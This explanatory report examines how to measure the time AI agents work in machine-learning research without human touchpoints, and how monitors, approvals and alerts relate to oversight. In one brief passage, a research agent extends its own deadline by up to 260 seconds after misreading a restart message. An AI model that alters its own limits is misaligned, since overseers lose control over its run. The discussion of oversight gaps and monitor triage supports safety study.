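# How Long AI Agents Run Between Human Touchpoints in Machine-Learning Research

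## What agents do in machine-learning research and why their unattended time is measured

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. In machine-learning research, the work of building and improving AI models, agents write code, launch experiments, monitor training jobs and read the results, and they can work for hours without a person checking on them. A touchpoint is a moment when a person gives an instruction, approves an action, answers a question, interrupts the agent or reviews its work. An unattended interval is the time between two successive touchpoints while the agent keeps working. AI companies and outside researchers have begun to measure unattended time as a sign of how far AI research already proceeds without people, but they have not agreed on a standard method.

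### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. A program around it, called a harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and sends the text to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for one specific action, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness performs the action, adds the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user.

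A turn is the work an agent does from one human message until it stops, whether because it has finished, it has a question, or someone interrupted it. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, gives the example of a user typing "fix the failing tests". In response, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

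Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. Long research work fills the window, and the harness then has to condense the conversation or start a new one, which is one reason a log can show a single night's work in several pieces. An agent can also hand part of its task to a subagent, an agent that it launches itself. The subagent has its own context window and returns a summary when it finishes, so the main conversation doesn't contain the subagent's individual steps.

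Whether the loop continues or waits for a person depends heavily on the permission settings. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In "Accept edits" mode, it can edit files and run common file commands without asking, but it still asks about other commands. In Auto mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. An agent left overnight in Manual mode may stop at its first command five minutes after the user leaves, while the same agent with the same request could work all night in Auto mode.

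A change in default settings can also lengthen unattended intervals across a whole company without any change in what the model can do. When Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. Recent versions start terminal sessions in Auto mode.

### One research task, from request to decision

A modest example is testing whether a new learning-rate schedule beats the old one. Training changes a model's internal numbers in many small steps. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the schedule sets how that size changes during training. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) describes a common schedule that raises the rate gradually from a small value (the warmup) and then lowers it along a cosine curve, often to near zero. The curve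 has to match the length of training, so the team must fix that length in advance. An alternative schedule, warmup–stable–decay, holds the rate constant for most of training and lowers it only at the end, so the team can decide late when to stop.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts research work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The scheme comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which split the phases into more than sixty tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). In the example, a person makes the first decision and asks an agent to compare the two schedules and recommend one.

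The agent next designs a fair test. It picks a model small enough to train with little compute and changes only the schedule. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a test, run before full-size training. A small stand-in model was trained for up to 500,000 steps, on about two trillion tokens, while the length of the final decay and the lowest learning rate were varied. At the 100,000-step scale, a decay of 20,000 steps already gave a lower final loss (a measure of prediction error) than the cosine schedule.

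To build the test, the agent edits the training code and settings, then tries a short run to catch crashes. If its permission settings require approval for these steps, the agent stops often to ask for it. It also has to ask the researcher how long the decay should last, because the original request didn't say.

The agent then submits the training job to a scheduler, the program that allocates a cluster's processors. The job needs monitoring because training jobs often fail. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an agent improves recommendation models. In one campaign, 1,252 runs finished and another 2,798 attempts failed or needed a retry, mostly because of temporary infrastructure faults. Agents already do much of this monitoring. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which agents succeeded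 at 79% of checks on training runs.

Analyzing results is difficult because partial runs can mislead and the differences between finished runs can be tiny. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares learning-rate schedules on a small model and finds that warmup–stable–decay has the higher loss throughout its constant phase, then drops quickly once the decay begins and ends at essentially the same loss as the others. Anyone who stopped that run halfway would have wrongly concluded that the schedule was worse. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), the best schedule that decayed linearly to zero had a loss only 0.77% lower than the best one that decayed to a tenth of its peak. Before reporting a winner on a margin that small, an agent should measure how much two identical runs differ by chance.

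Finally, somebody decides whether to adopt the schedule, test it at a larger scale or drop it. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division in engineering, where humans supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. So people tend to be involved at the start and end of a task, but they also step in partway through. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, meaning human input after launch that changes or corrects the work.

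Some researchers also let the agent decide which changes to keep. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent redesigned an image-recognition model over about ten weeks. For each of roughly a hundred ideas, the agent wrote down its reasoning, changed the code, submitted one job, read the result, and reverted the change unless it beat the current best. The published record lists nine human interventions, including the opening brief and the closing of the project, which were more than a week apart on average.

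It is hard to tell from a count of interventions how much people shaped the work or how often they checked it. The record has only nine entries in ten weeks, but one entry records the agent being given five example directions, and its later ideas included adaptations of all five. The record also leaves out any occasion when a researcher looked at the log and changed nothing.

### Why waiting for training jobs changes the picture

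Tests in ordinary programming often finish in seconds or minutes, so the agent is busy for most of its turn and the user may well still be at the keyboard. A machine-learning training job, however, can take hours. In *MLE Agents*, the median time from submitting a job to getting its results was 3.54 hours, including the queue and the evaluation. Safdar and Saadeldin reported a median of about 2.5 hours, and their longest job ran for about six days. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three agents each produced research papers from start to finish, and experiments took 67% to 83% of the total time.

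*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest breakdown of how agents spend their time. Four agents trained a small language model for 104 hours, or about 416 agent-hours in total. They spent about 9% of that time reasoning or running tool calls (3.6% on reasoning alone) and 87% waiting for jobs. The median burst of agent work, which the paper calls a turn, lasted 4 seconds, compared with 1.6 hours for a reinforcement-learning job. Humans gave no research advice during the campaign, although an operator kept the machines running. The length of a run could therefore be reported as 4 seconds or 104 hours, depending on whether one times aTurn or the whole campaign.

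Some machine-learning research moves faster. Fortune (2026) reported that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's agent ran continuously for two days and completed 700 experiments on a small language model, or about one every four minutes if they ran one after another. A run like that contains far more decisions than a two-day run of one long job.

How an agent waits also affects the log. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent at first kept checking with the scheduler whether its job had finished. They changed its instructions so that it ended its turn right after submitting a job, and an automatic signal restarted it when the job left the queue. Measuring only the time the agent is active would give much shorter stretches after this change, even though human involvement stayed the same.

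### What people hope to learn from unattended time

One reason to measure unattended time is to find out how much work people delegate. If an agent used to come back every ten minutes and now works alone for a night, that may mean people are handing over more. Anthropic's study of Claude Code used turn length to estimate how long agents run without human involvement, but called it an imperfect proxy. Delegation can grow while turns get shorter, because a more capable model may finish the same work sooner and subagents can work in parallel. More ambitious requests make turns longer. In machine-learning research, the measured time also includes waiting, so a slower cluster makes a run longer even if people delegate no more than before.

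Safety researchers care more about how long an error could continue before a person sees it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight separately from the amount of automation, and defines it as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. Giving instructions to coding agents without supervising them reduces oversight. Agents may also make errors that humans find harder to notice, and they produce more code and experiments to review. Chan and colleagues also see ways that agents could increase oversight, since agents leave extensive logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with an employee. An automatic monitor may therefore have run throughout an interval without human contact, and the interval's length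 alone doesn't show whether one did.

Managers and people who forecast AI progress want to know whether human attention is the bottleneck. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects human review to hold up AI development if people cannot review code as fast as its models write it. OpenAI says more generally that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and it names computing power as another limit. Long unattended intervals don't show whether human attention is the bottleneck, because the agent may have needed no help or may have needed it when everyone was busy.

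These are three different questions, and a single number answers them poorly, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent testing the learning-rate schedule asks a question, a researcher answers it at 18:30, and no human input follows until 08:30. The unattended interval is 14 hours, but the log shows seven agent processes of two hours each. An agent process is one continuous execution of an agent, from its start to its exit or restart.

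The 14-hour figure overstates how much work was delegated. In the proportions that Zhou and colleagues found, the agent would spend about half an hour of the night reasoning and twelve hours waiting for jobs. The figure may also understate how long a mistake could go unseen. If the agent had introduced a bug by 17:00 and the researcher answered its question without opening the file, the bug would have been in the code for at least fifteen and a half hours by 08:30, and it would stay there if nobody checked the code that morning. The interval is nearly useless for identifying the bottleneck, which would require knowing whether a finished result waited for a human decision during the night, and for how long.

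Anyone who wants better answers from such a log must first define what counts as a run and what counts as a touchpoint. They can then measure how long runs last and count the interruptions, questions and approvals. These figures let them compare run length with the task horizon and work out how far apart human checks should be. The task horizon is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They also have to link the agent processes that belong to the same work, or the night above will be counted as seven short runs. Finally, they have to report all this in enough detail for an outsider to check it.

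## Deciding what counts as a run and as a human touchpoint

Runs and touchpoints have no standard definitions, so analysts have to choose their own, and two careful analysts can get very different figures from the same log.

### Choosing the unit

There are five common units, each with its own starting and ending events.

| Unit | Starts when | Ends when | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | A person sends a message | The agent finishes or asks a question, or a person interrupts it | How long does an agent work on one message? |
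| Agent process | The agent program starts | It exits or restarts | How long does one execution stay productive? |
| Session | A person opens a conversation | The person closes or abandons it | How do a person and an agent work together? |
| Task | A person asks for a result | A person accepts, rejects or drops the result | How much work do people delegate? |
| Chain | Human input sets off the first process | The next human input arrives, or no further process starts | How long does work go on without people? |

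The turn is the easiest unit to get from a product's logs, but the word has several meanings. By Anthropic's definition, a question from the agent ends the turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of almost 18,000 coding sessions by open-source developers, counts a turn from the user's prompt to the agent's response, even if the agent asks a question along the way. An agent that works for 20 minutes, asks something and then works for two hours has two turns by Anthropic's definition but may have only one by *SWE-chat*'s. In *Codified Context* (2026), which covers 283 sessions on one codebase, a turn is a single step by an agent, and 2,801 human prompts led to 16,522 agent turns, or about six per prompt.

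Human contact can also occur during a turn. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the documentation for building Codex into other programs, describes how a person can "steer" a running turn by adding a message without starting a new turn. An analyst who looked only at when turns started would miss that message and overestimate the time between human touchpoints.

The length of an agent process often depends on a timer. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent that ran for tens of hours. It tended to become less active and fall into idle loops after a few hours, so the researchers reset it every hour and let it keep its notes in files. No process could last longer than an hour, however long the work went on. How long an agent stays productive before it needs a restart may well matter to engineers, but it doesn't measure human involvement.

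A session lasts as long as someone leaves the conversation open, and the agent may be idle for much of that time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for human input. Anthropic also found that the average number of human interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, but this doesn't show that the interventions came further apart, because the sessions may also have become shorter.

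One remedy is to remove idle time. Baumann and colleagues leave out any period of more than two minutes in which neither the agent nor the user does anything. This works when a developer goes to lunch. But in machine-learning research, the agent may sit idle for hours while a training job runs, and the rule would remove those hours too.

The task is the unit closest to what people mean by delegation and the natural one to compare with the task horizon, but it is hard to tell from a log where a task begins and ends. Baumann and colleagues tried to match sessions to commits, which are saved sets of changes to a codebase, but could do so unambiguously for only 47.7% of sessions, because one session can contribute to several commits and several sessions to one.

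The chain is the best unit for the safety question of how long work goes on without a person, although someone first has to link each process to the one that started it. Scheduled agents can make a chain much longer than the time spent working. OpenAI's Codex glossary defines a "heartbeat" as a recurring wake-up that returns the agent to the same conversation. If a person sets up a heartbeat in March and never touches it again, the chain is six months long by September, even if the agent works for five minutes a day. A chain's length should therefore be reported with the hours of actual work.

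### Which human contacts count

A touchpoint may show that a person was present, looked at the work, or changed it. Few touchpoints show all three, so counting almost any kind is open to some objection.

Timing starts at the launch instruction, since it is a human decision made at a known time. But it isn't a check on the work, because there is no work yet. If a report counts the launch as a touchpoint, a run with one touchpoint had no human contact after it began.

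Scripted messages can also look like human ones in logs. In *Is this machine playing?*, a script sent the agent "Begin" as a user message at the start of each session, and another asking it to carry on whenever it stopped. People send similar messages. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions in code editors, describes users who give detailed instructions at the start and then mostly type "continue" or "go on". A "continue" should count as a human touchpoint only if a person typed it, because that person was there and could have typed something else.

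An approval can reasonably count as a touchpoint because the agent can't proceed without it and the person could have refused. But it covers one action, often a trivial one, and the person may know nothing about the rest of the work. Approvals can also far outnumber other touchpoints. An agent that asks for permission every three minutes has twenty touchpoints an hour, even if nobody has looked at its results all day. A single click can also cover later actions, since OpenAI's software lets a user approve something for the whole session. In that case, only the click counts as a touchpoint.

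A person's answer to an agent's question is better evidence of human direction than an approval, because the person must at least have read the question, and the answer usually contains something the agent needed. It is still weak evidence that the person inspected the agent's work, since people can often answer without opening the code.

Interruptions are the least controversial touchpoints to count, because the person stepped in without being asked and so was probably watching. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back on the agent's output in 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss most human correction, which came after the agent had responded.

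A passive look at a dashboard is harder to classify, because the person could have stepped in and chose not to. A lot of supervision works this way. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). If looks never count as touchpoints, most of that watching goes unrecorded.

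But an open page is weak evidence that a person has checked the agent's work. Nobody may be at the screen, or the page may show a healthy loss curve while the agent trains on the wrong data. Some views may also be missing from the log. For example, a program built on OpenAI's software can display a stored conversation without resuming it, which does not trigger the usual notice that a conversation has started.

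Review after the work is done is often the most careful human contact, but it comes too late to interrupt the unattended interval. If an agent worked unseen for 14 hours, the interval is still 14 hours even if someone reads every line the next day. The review can end the time during which an error stays hidden. Reviews also tend not to appear in the log. Anthropic points out that an agent that seems to act alone in its API traffic (requests from customers' own software) may have human review later that the company can't observe.

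Reviewing the code can miss some of what the agent did to produce it, because a command that deletes data or a file read that exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of the developers in the survey who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

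### Clicks, automatic checks and unopened alerts

The most common hard case is probably an approval that someone clicks without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying close attention after enough prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That number is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces the prompts.

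When the survey asked developers directly, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. People may misremember or play down such a habit, and Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample, but unread approvals are probably not rare.

A log can't show which approvals followed a careful reading. According to Anthropic's *monitoring usage* documentation page, Claude Code can record the time spent waiting for a permission decision separately from the time spent carrying out the action, so an analyst could pick out approvals that took half a second. But a slow approval is ambiguous, because the person may have been reading carefully or doing something else. It seems best to count every click by a person as an approval, not a review, and to test separately whether reviewers catch errors.

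An automatic approval should not count as a human touchpoint, because no person is involved at the time. If it did count, an agent in Auto mode could collect hundreds of touchpoints overnight with nobody present. A person's decision to write the approval rule or switch on the mode counts once, when they make it. Anthropic's documentation lists a log field for the source of each permission decision, which may be a configuration setting, a hook (a script that runs automatically at a set point) or the user, so automatic approvals are easy to exclude. The same reasoning applies to the automatic review in OpenAI's Codex, in which a model judges eligible approval requests.

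Review by another AI is harder to classify, because it can improve the work a great deal. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reports five runs in which an agent chose a research question, carried out the study and wrote a paper. A second AI then re-ran each study and raised 40 findings in total, of which the research agent adopted 29 fully and 11 in part. In one run, the reviewer noticed that control tests with shuffled data had produced changes as large as those from the real data, and the agent rewrote its main result to say that it had not established the effect.

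That was a real check on quality, and a report should mention it. But no person learned anything about the work from it, so it isn't a human touchpoint. Similarly, Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report separately the alerts that AI agents resolve by themselves.

An alert counts as a touchpoint only when a person opens it. Pistillo and colleagues separate the delay from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert to human review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the time to the alert was a small part of the total delay. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the shutdown came 2.5 hours after that.

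In that incident, a person opened the alert quickly, but most alerts never reach anyone. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic figures of roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week. AI systems filter and summarise them, and people review about 50. Counting every alert as a touchpoint would therefore count about 2,000 for each one that a person reviewed.

### The overnight example in full

In the invented overnight example described earlier, the researcher asks the agent at 18:00 to compare the two learning-rate schedules. At 18:20 the agent asks how long the final decay should last, and its process ends. The researcher answers at 18:30 and goes home. The answer starts a new process, and a script then restarts the agent every two hours, so seven processes run between 18:30 and 08:30, when the researcher returns and types the next instruction.

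Training jobs take 8 of those 14 hours, and the agent is active for the other 6. This agent is much busier than those in Zhou and colleagues' campaign, which spent most of their time waiting. At 22:30 the researcher opens the dashboard at home, looks at the loss curves and changes nothing.

| Reported length | What it measures | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Longest agent process | 14 hours divided into 7 equal processes |
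| 6 hours | Time the agent was active | 14 hours minus 8 hours of training |
| 10 hours | Longest gap between touchpoints if the glance counts | 22:30 to 08:30 |
| 14 hours | Longest gap between human inputs | 18:30 to 08:30 |

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 2-hour figure depends on the script's timer. If the timer were hourly, the figure would fall to 1 hour, even though the researcher would be no more involved. Someone who mistook the script's restart messages for human input would also get 2 hours for the longest gap between human inputs, which would be wrong. The 6-hour figure is the total time the agent was active, added up from separate bursts through the night, so it can't show how long the researcher was away.

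Whether 10 or 14 hours is the better figure depends on what might have gone wrong. If a training run had started to fail and its loss was shooting upwards, the researcher would probably have seen that at 22:30, so 10 hours is fairer. But 14 hours is fairer if the agent had misread the request and was comparing the wrong schedules, because the curves would have looked normal and the researcher's glance would not have caught the mistake.

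The session lasted 14.5 hours, from 18:00 to 08:30, but not all of that was unattended, because the researcher answered a question partway through. The ten minutes the agent spent waiting for the answer don't count as its working time, because nothing was running.

Fujimura's longest run is a real case with the same ambiguity. The agent took 18 hours and 1 minute to produce a draft. Usage limits stopped it for 6 hours and 18 minutes of that, leaving 11 hours and 43 minutes of "active" time. Another AI agent restarted it four times with fixed messages. The human had set an access key and opened a terminal, but did nothing else. The AI review then took 73 minutes and the agent's response took 75, so the whole stretch without human input was at least 20 hours and 29 minutes.

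A headline could accurately give this run's length as 11, 18 or 20 hours. Fujimura's active time includes waiting for experiments to finish, but the 6 hours in the overnight example do not. Fujimura lists elapsed time, stops and inputs separately, so readers can work out the figure they need. The times come from the managing agent's records. In three runs, the research agent had mistaken an old restart message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds.

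### Counting rules

These rules are a proposal. They favour figures that another analyst could recalculate from the same log.

1. Name the unit and the events that start and end it. A "turn" can be one step by an agent or a whole evening's work.
2. For questions about oversight, lead with the longest gap between human inputs and measure it across restarts. A script that restarts the agent doesn't put a person in the room.
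3. Let only people create touchpoints. List scripted messages, automatic approvals, AI reviews and unopened alerts separately, because they may improve the work without any person learning about it.
4. Record passive looks as their own type, and give the gap with and without them. Logs miss many looks, and the value of a look depends on what was on the screen.
5. Treat an approval as contact about one action. If approvals are frequent, also give the gap without them, or habitual clicking will make a neglected afternoon look closely supervised.
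6. Split the unattended interval into agent activity, waiting for jobs and other stops. Leave out time when all work has stopped until a person replies, since that measures the person's delay.
7. Date a later review by when the person did it, and state whether they checked the code, the actions or only a summary. An error in something they didn't check can stay hidden after the review.

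## Measuring how long a run lasts, in time and in steps

After deciding what counts as a run, an analyst can measure its length in hours, in steps the agent took, in the amount of text it produced, or in the work it did per human instruction. None of these measures autonomy directly, and each can change a lot even when people give the agent the same amount of freedom.

### Clock time and active time

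Wall-clock time covers everything between the start and end of a run, including any waiting. It suits questions about oversight, because a faulty training job keeps wasting processor time even while the agent is idle. But it depends heavily on the speed of the equipment. In the overnight example, the agent is active for 6 hours and training jobs take the other 8. The same work would take 10 hours instead of 14 with a cluster twice as fast, or 11 hours with an agent twice as fast.

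Anthropic says its Fast Mode makes Opus 4.6 generate output 2.5 times faster than usual. How much this shortens a run depends on how much of the run is spent generating text. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of an iPhone app, one after another. The night's work took 14.6 hours, and the model was working for 26% of that time, or about 3.8 hours. A model 2.5 times faster would have shortened the night's work by about 16%, to 12.3 hours, whereas it would shorten a turn spent entirely on generating text by 60%.

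Active time excludes waiting, so it is a better measure of how much the agent did, but deciding what counts as waiting is difficult. Blahunka timed each tool call from the request to the result, and each background command until the notice that it had finished. When two calls overlapped, Blahunka assigned the shared time to the more expensive one to avoid double counting. The rest of each turn counted as model time, and the time between the end of a turn and the next message counted as idle. An AI agent sorted the time into these categories, and Blahunka expects that it misclassified about 10% of it, or almost an hour and a half.

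In machine-learning research, rules like these can count the same wait as active or idle, depending on how the agent handles the job. If an agent runs a script that submits a three-hour training job and returns only when the job ends, the log shows a three-hour tool call, which looks like activity. If the agent instead ends its turn after submitting the job, as Safdar and Saadeldin's agent did, the log shows three idle hours. A report on active time should therefore give model time, tool time and time waiting for jobs separately, and take the last of these from the scheduler's records if possible.

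Parallel work shortens the clock time too. An agent that runs four two-hour tests in sequence takes eight hours, but four subagents could run them side by side in two. The total is eight agent-hours either way. Agent-hours, however, can grow without any run getting longer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents' hours at the company outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1. A person could reach that ratio by running six agents at once, none for more than an hour.

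The ratio also depends on how the study counted hours. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the study left out waits longer than 30 minutes and assumed that employees work 40 hours a week. The agents' total may therefore still include shorter waits.

The total running time of a group of agents can far exceed the elapsed time. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI used about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If all the agents ran throughout, their combined running time was about 880,000 hours, or roughly a century.

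Whichever scale an analyst picks, the times should come from log timestamps, not the agent's own account. *Why can't agents tell the time?* (PHP Boy Scout, 2026) gives an anecdote about an agent that reported having used about fifty minutes when it was four minutes into a 90-minute task.

### Counting steps and tokens

A count of tool calls depends less on hardware speed than elapsed time does. A training job can take six hours instead of three without adding any calls. The count also gives a rough idea of how many chances the agent had to do something wrong, although it treats a low-risk action, such as listing a folder, the same as a riskier one, such as deleting it.

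The count depends on how the agent uses its tools. An agent can edit twenty files with one command or with twenty separate calls. Waiting can also inflate the count. An agent that checks its training jobs every five minutes would make 96 calls during the 8 hours of training in the overnight example without changing anything, so it helps to list status checks separately. The analyst must also decide whether a subagent's calls belong to the run that launched it.

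Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people and studied internal Claude Code data. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of that research, reports that the number of consecutive actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 in six months. This is good evidence that the agents took more steps on their own, but it doesn't show that they worked unattended for twice as long, since they may also have become faster at each step.

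Tokens measure how much text the model reads or writes, so they come closest to measuring the computing the model uses. They don't include the computing used by the training jobs it launches, which may be far larger. Input tokens are a particularly poor guide to run length, because the harness sends the growing conversation back to the model after every tool call. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the harness never condenses the text, 100 steps add 100,000 tokens, but the model processes about 5 million tokens of input. Output tokens avoid this repetition, but they still rise when a new model reasons at greater length or writes more.

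Output tokens are more useful for estimating how much there is for people to check. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) describes how Wilmers and colleagues converted tokens into reading time, assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. An employee in engineering and research would need 424 hours to read everything their agents wrote in a 168-hour week, which implies about 8.5 million tokens per person. Nobody needs to read all of it, but at this volume people can't oversee agents by reading all their output.

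### Work done per instruction

Another approach is to divide the agent's work by the number of human instructions. Unlike elapsed time or a token count, this connects the amount of work directly to one kind of touchpoint. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) applies it to about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026.

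A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take almost ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

The study also used a classifier, a model that read each session, to list the meaningful decisions and attribute each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent took about eight actions per turn in sessions where users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Actions per instruction therefore seem to rise with delegation.

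Runs also tend to be longer when the user is more skilled. In typical novice sessions, a prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. However, a classifier judged expertise partly by how precisely people framed their directions. A precise request gives the agent more to work on before it needs to return to the user, so some of this link may come from how expertise was measured.

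The adjusted gap is also much smaller. After controlling for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found that each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. If those effects compound over four steps, experts get about 40% more actions and 60% more output than novices, compared with more than twice the actions and five times the output before adjustment. A company could therefore raise its actions per instruction by hiring experienced people or changing the mix of tasks, without changing its agents or the rules about when they must stop.

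The number of actions per instruction also depends on how people write their messages. A researcher who puts three requests in one message will get a higher ratio than one who sends them separately, and typing "continue" after every pause lowers it. The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so it probably excludes many of the scripted and scheduled runs that matter most for overnight research.

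### Where the 80% idle figure comes from

Pistillo and colleagues argue that the steps still done by people are slowing AI research down, citing an estimate that Claude sessions are idle about 80% of the time. They attribute the estimate to a study by Wilmers and colleagues, which Anthropic published on 16 October 2026. That study concerned Anthropic's own workforce, so the figure isn't an estimate for all Claude users.

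Accounts of the 80% figure differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, gives it as the share of elapsed session time that agents spent waiting for human input, but the article's summary line gives it as the share of session *delays* that came from waiting for people. If delays made up only a tenth of a session, the second reading would mean that agents spent just 8% of the session waiting for people. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, supports the first reading and specifies that the sessions were interactive, meaning that a person was directing the agent in a conversation.

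This kind of idle time is almost the opposite of unattended work, because the agent is waiting for a person to reply. A low idle share could mean that people reply quickly or that agents rarely need a reply, which have very different implications for autonomy.

The idle share doesn't measure how long runs last, either. An hour-long session that is 80% idle contains 12 minutes of work, which could be one 12-minute turn or sixteen 45-second turns. The share also depends on whether long absences count, so anyone who publishes an idle share should state the longest wait included.

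An 80% idle share isn't necessarily bad, either. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The idle share is better evidence that human attention is scarce than that it is wasted, because someone who runs five sessions and attends to one at a time may be fully occupied while each session waits for most of the day.

### Anthropic's study of turn length

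The best-known figures on run length come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of millions of interactions in Claude Code and the company's public API. The run lengths come only from Claude Code, because Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate API requests into one stretch of work. They cover all interactive Claude Code use, most of which is software engineering.

The study timed each turn from when the agent started working to when it stopped. The median length was about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

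The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile of turn duration, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January. These figures are seven-day rolling averages, and they measure turns, not steps or sessions. Turns are easily confused with steps. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, for example, gives the median as 45 seconds per "work step", although a single turn can include many steps.

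Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain the rise, because it was smooth and did not jump with each new release. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool, that they gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so a gain in capability could also produce a smooth rise. The newsletter Latent Space reads the same chart as showing a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out, which would fit a larger role for the models.

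Anthropic offers two possible reasons for the decline. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The growth in users could lower the 99.9th percentile even if existing users changed nothing. If 1,000 of a million weekly turns last more than 45 minutes, the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If new users then add another million turns, all of them short, only one turn in 2,000 lasts that long, and the 99.9th percentile falls to the length of the 2,000th-longest turn.

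Growth in the user base may also have held down the median turn length while established users' turns got longer, because newcomers have less experience and are less likely to let the agent run without approvals. Following a fixed group of users over time would show whether that happened.

The headline figure is evidence that some people let agents work for longer, but it doesn't show how many. If a typical session has about four turns, one turn in a thousand means at most about one session in 250, and a small group of enthusiasts could account for most of those. Ordinary use barely changed. Anthropic argues that the longest turns show the most ambitious uses and where autonomy is heading. Rare long runs also matter a lot for oversight, and the use of agents for research inside AI companies probably resembles extreme use more than typical use.

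The same study compares these durations with estimates by METR, an evaluation organisation, of the length of tasks that models can complete, but warns that the two are not directly comparable.

Other companies that copy the method will need to decide when a turn ends. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also uses Claude Code data and focuses on the top percentile of turn lengths, but it defines a turn as a sequence of interactions bounded by human input. If an agent finishes at 17:10 and the next message arrives at 09:00 the next day, an analyst who timed the turn up to that message would add almost 16 hours of idle time. A turn with 2 minutes of work and a permission prompt left unanswered for 30 minutes could also count as either 2 or 32 minutes, depending on whether the analyst includes the wait.

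### Summarising very unequal runs

Most runs are short and a few are extremely long, so no single average describes them well. For example, if 99 turns lasted 45 seconds each and one lasted 45 minutes, the median would be 45 seconds, the mean about 72 seconds, and the maximum 45 minutes.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 45 seconds |
| Geometric mean (the average taken on a logarithmic scale) | 47 seconds |
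| Mean | 72 seconds |
| Average length of the turn in progress at a random moment of agent time | 17 minutes |
| Longest turn | 45 minutes |
| Share of agent time in turns of 30 minutes or more | 38% |

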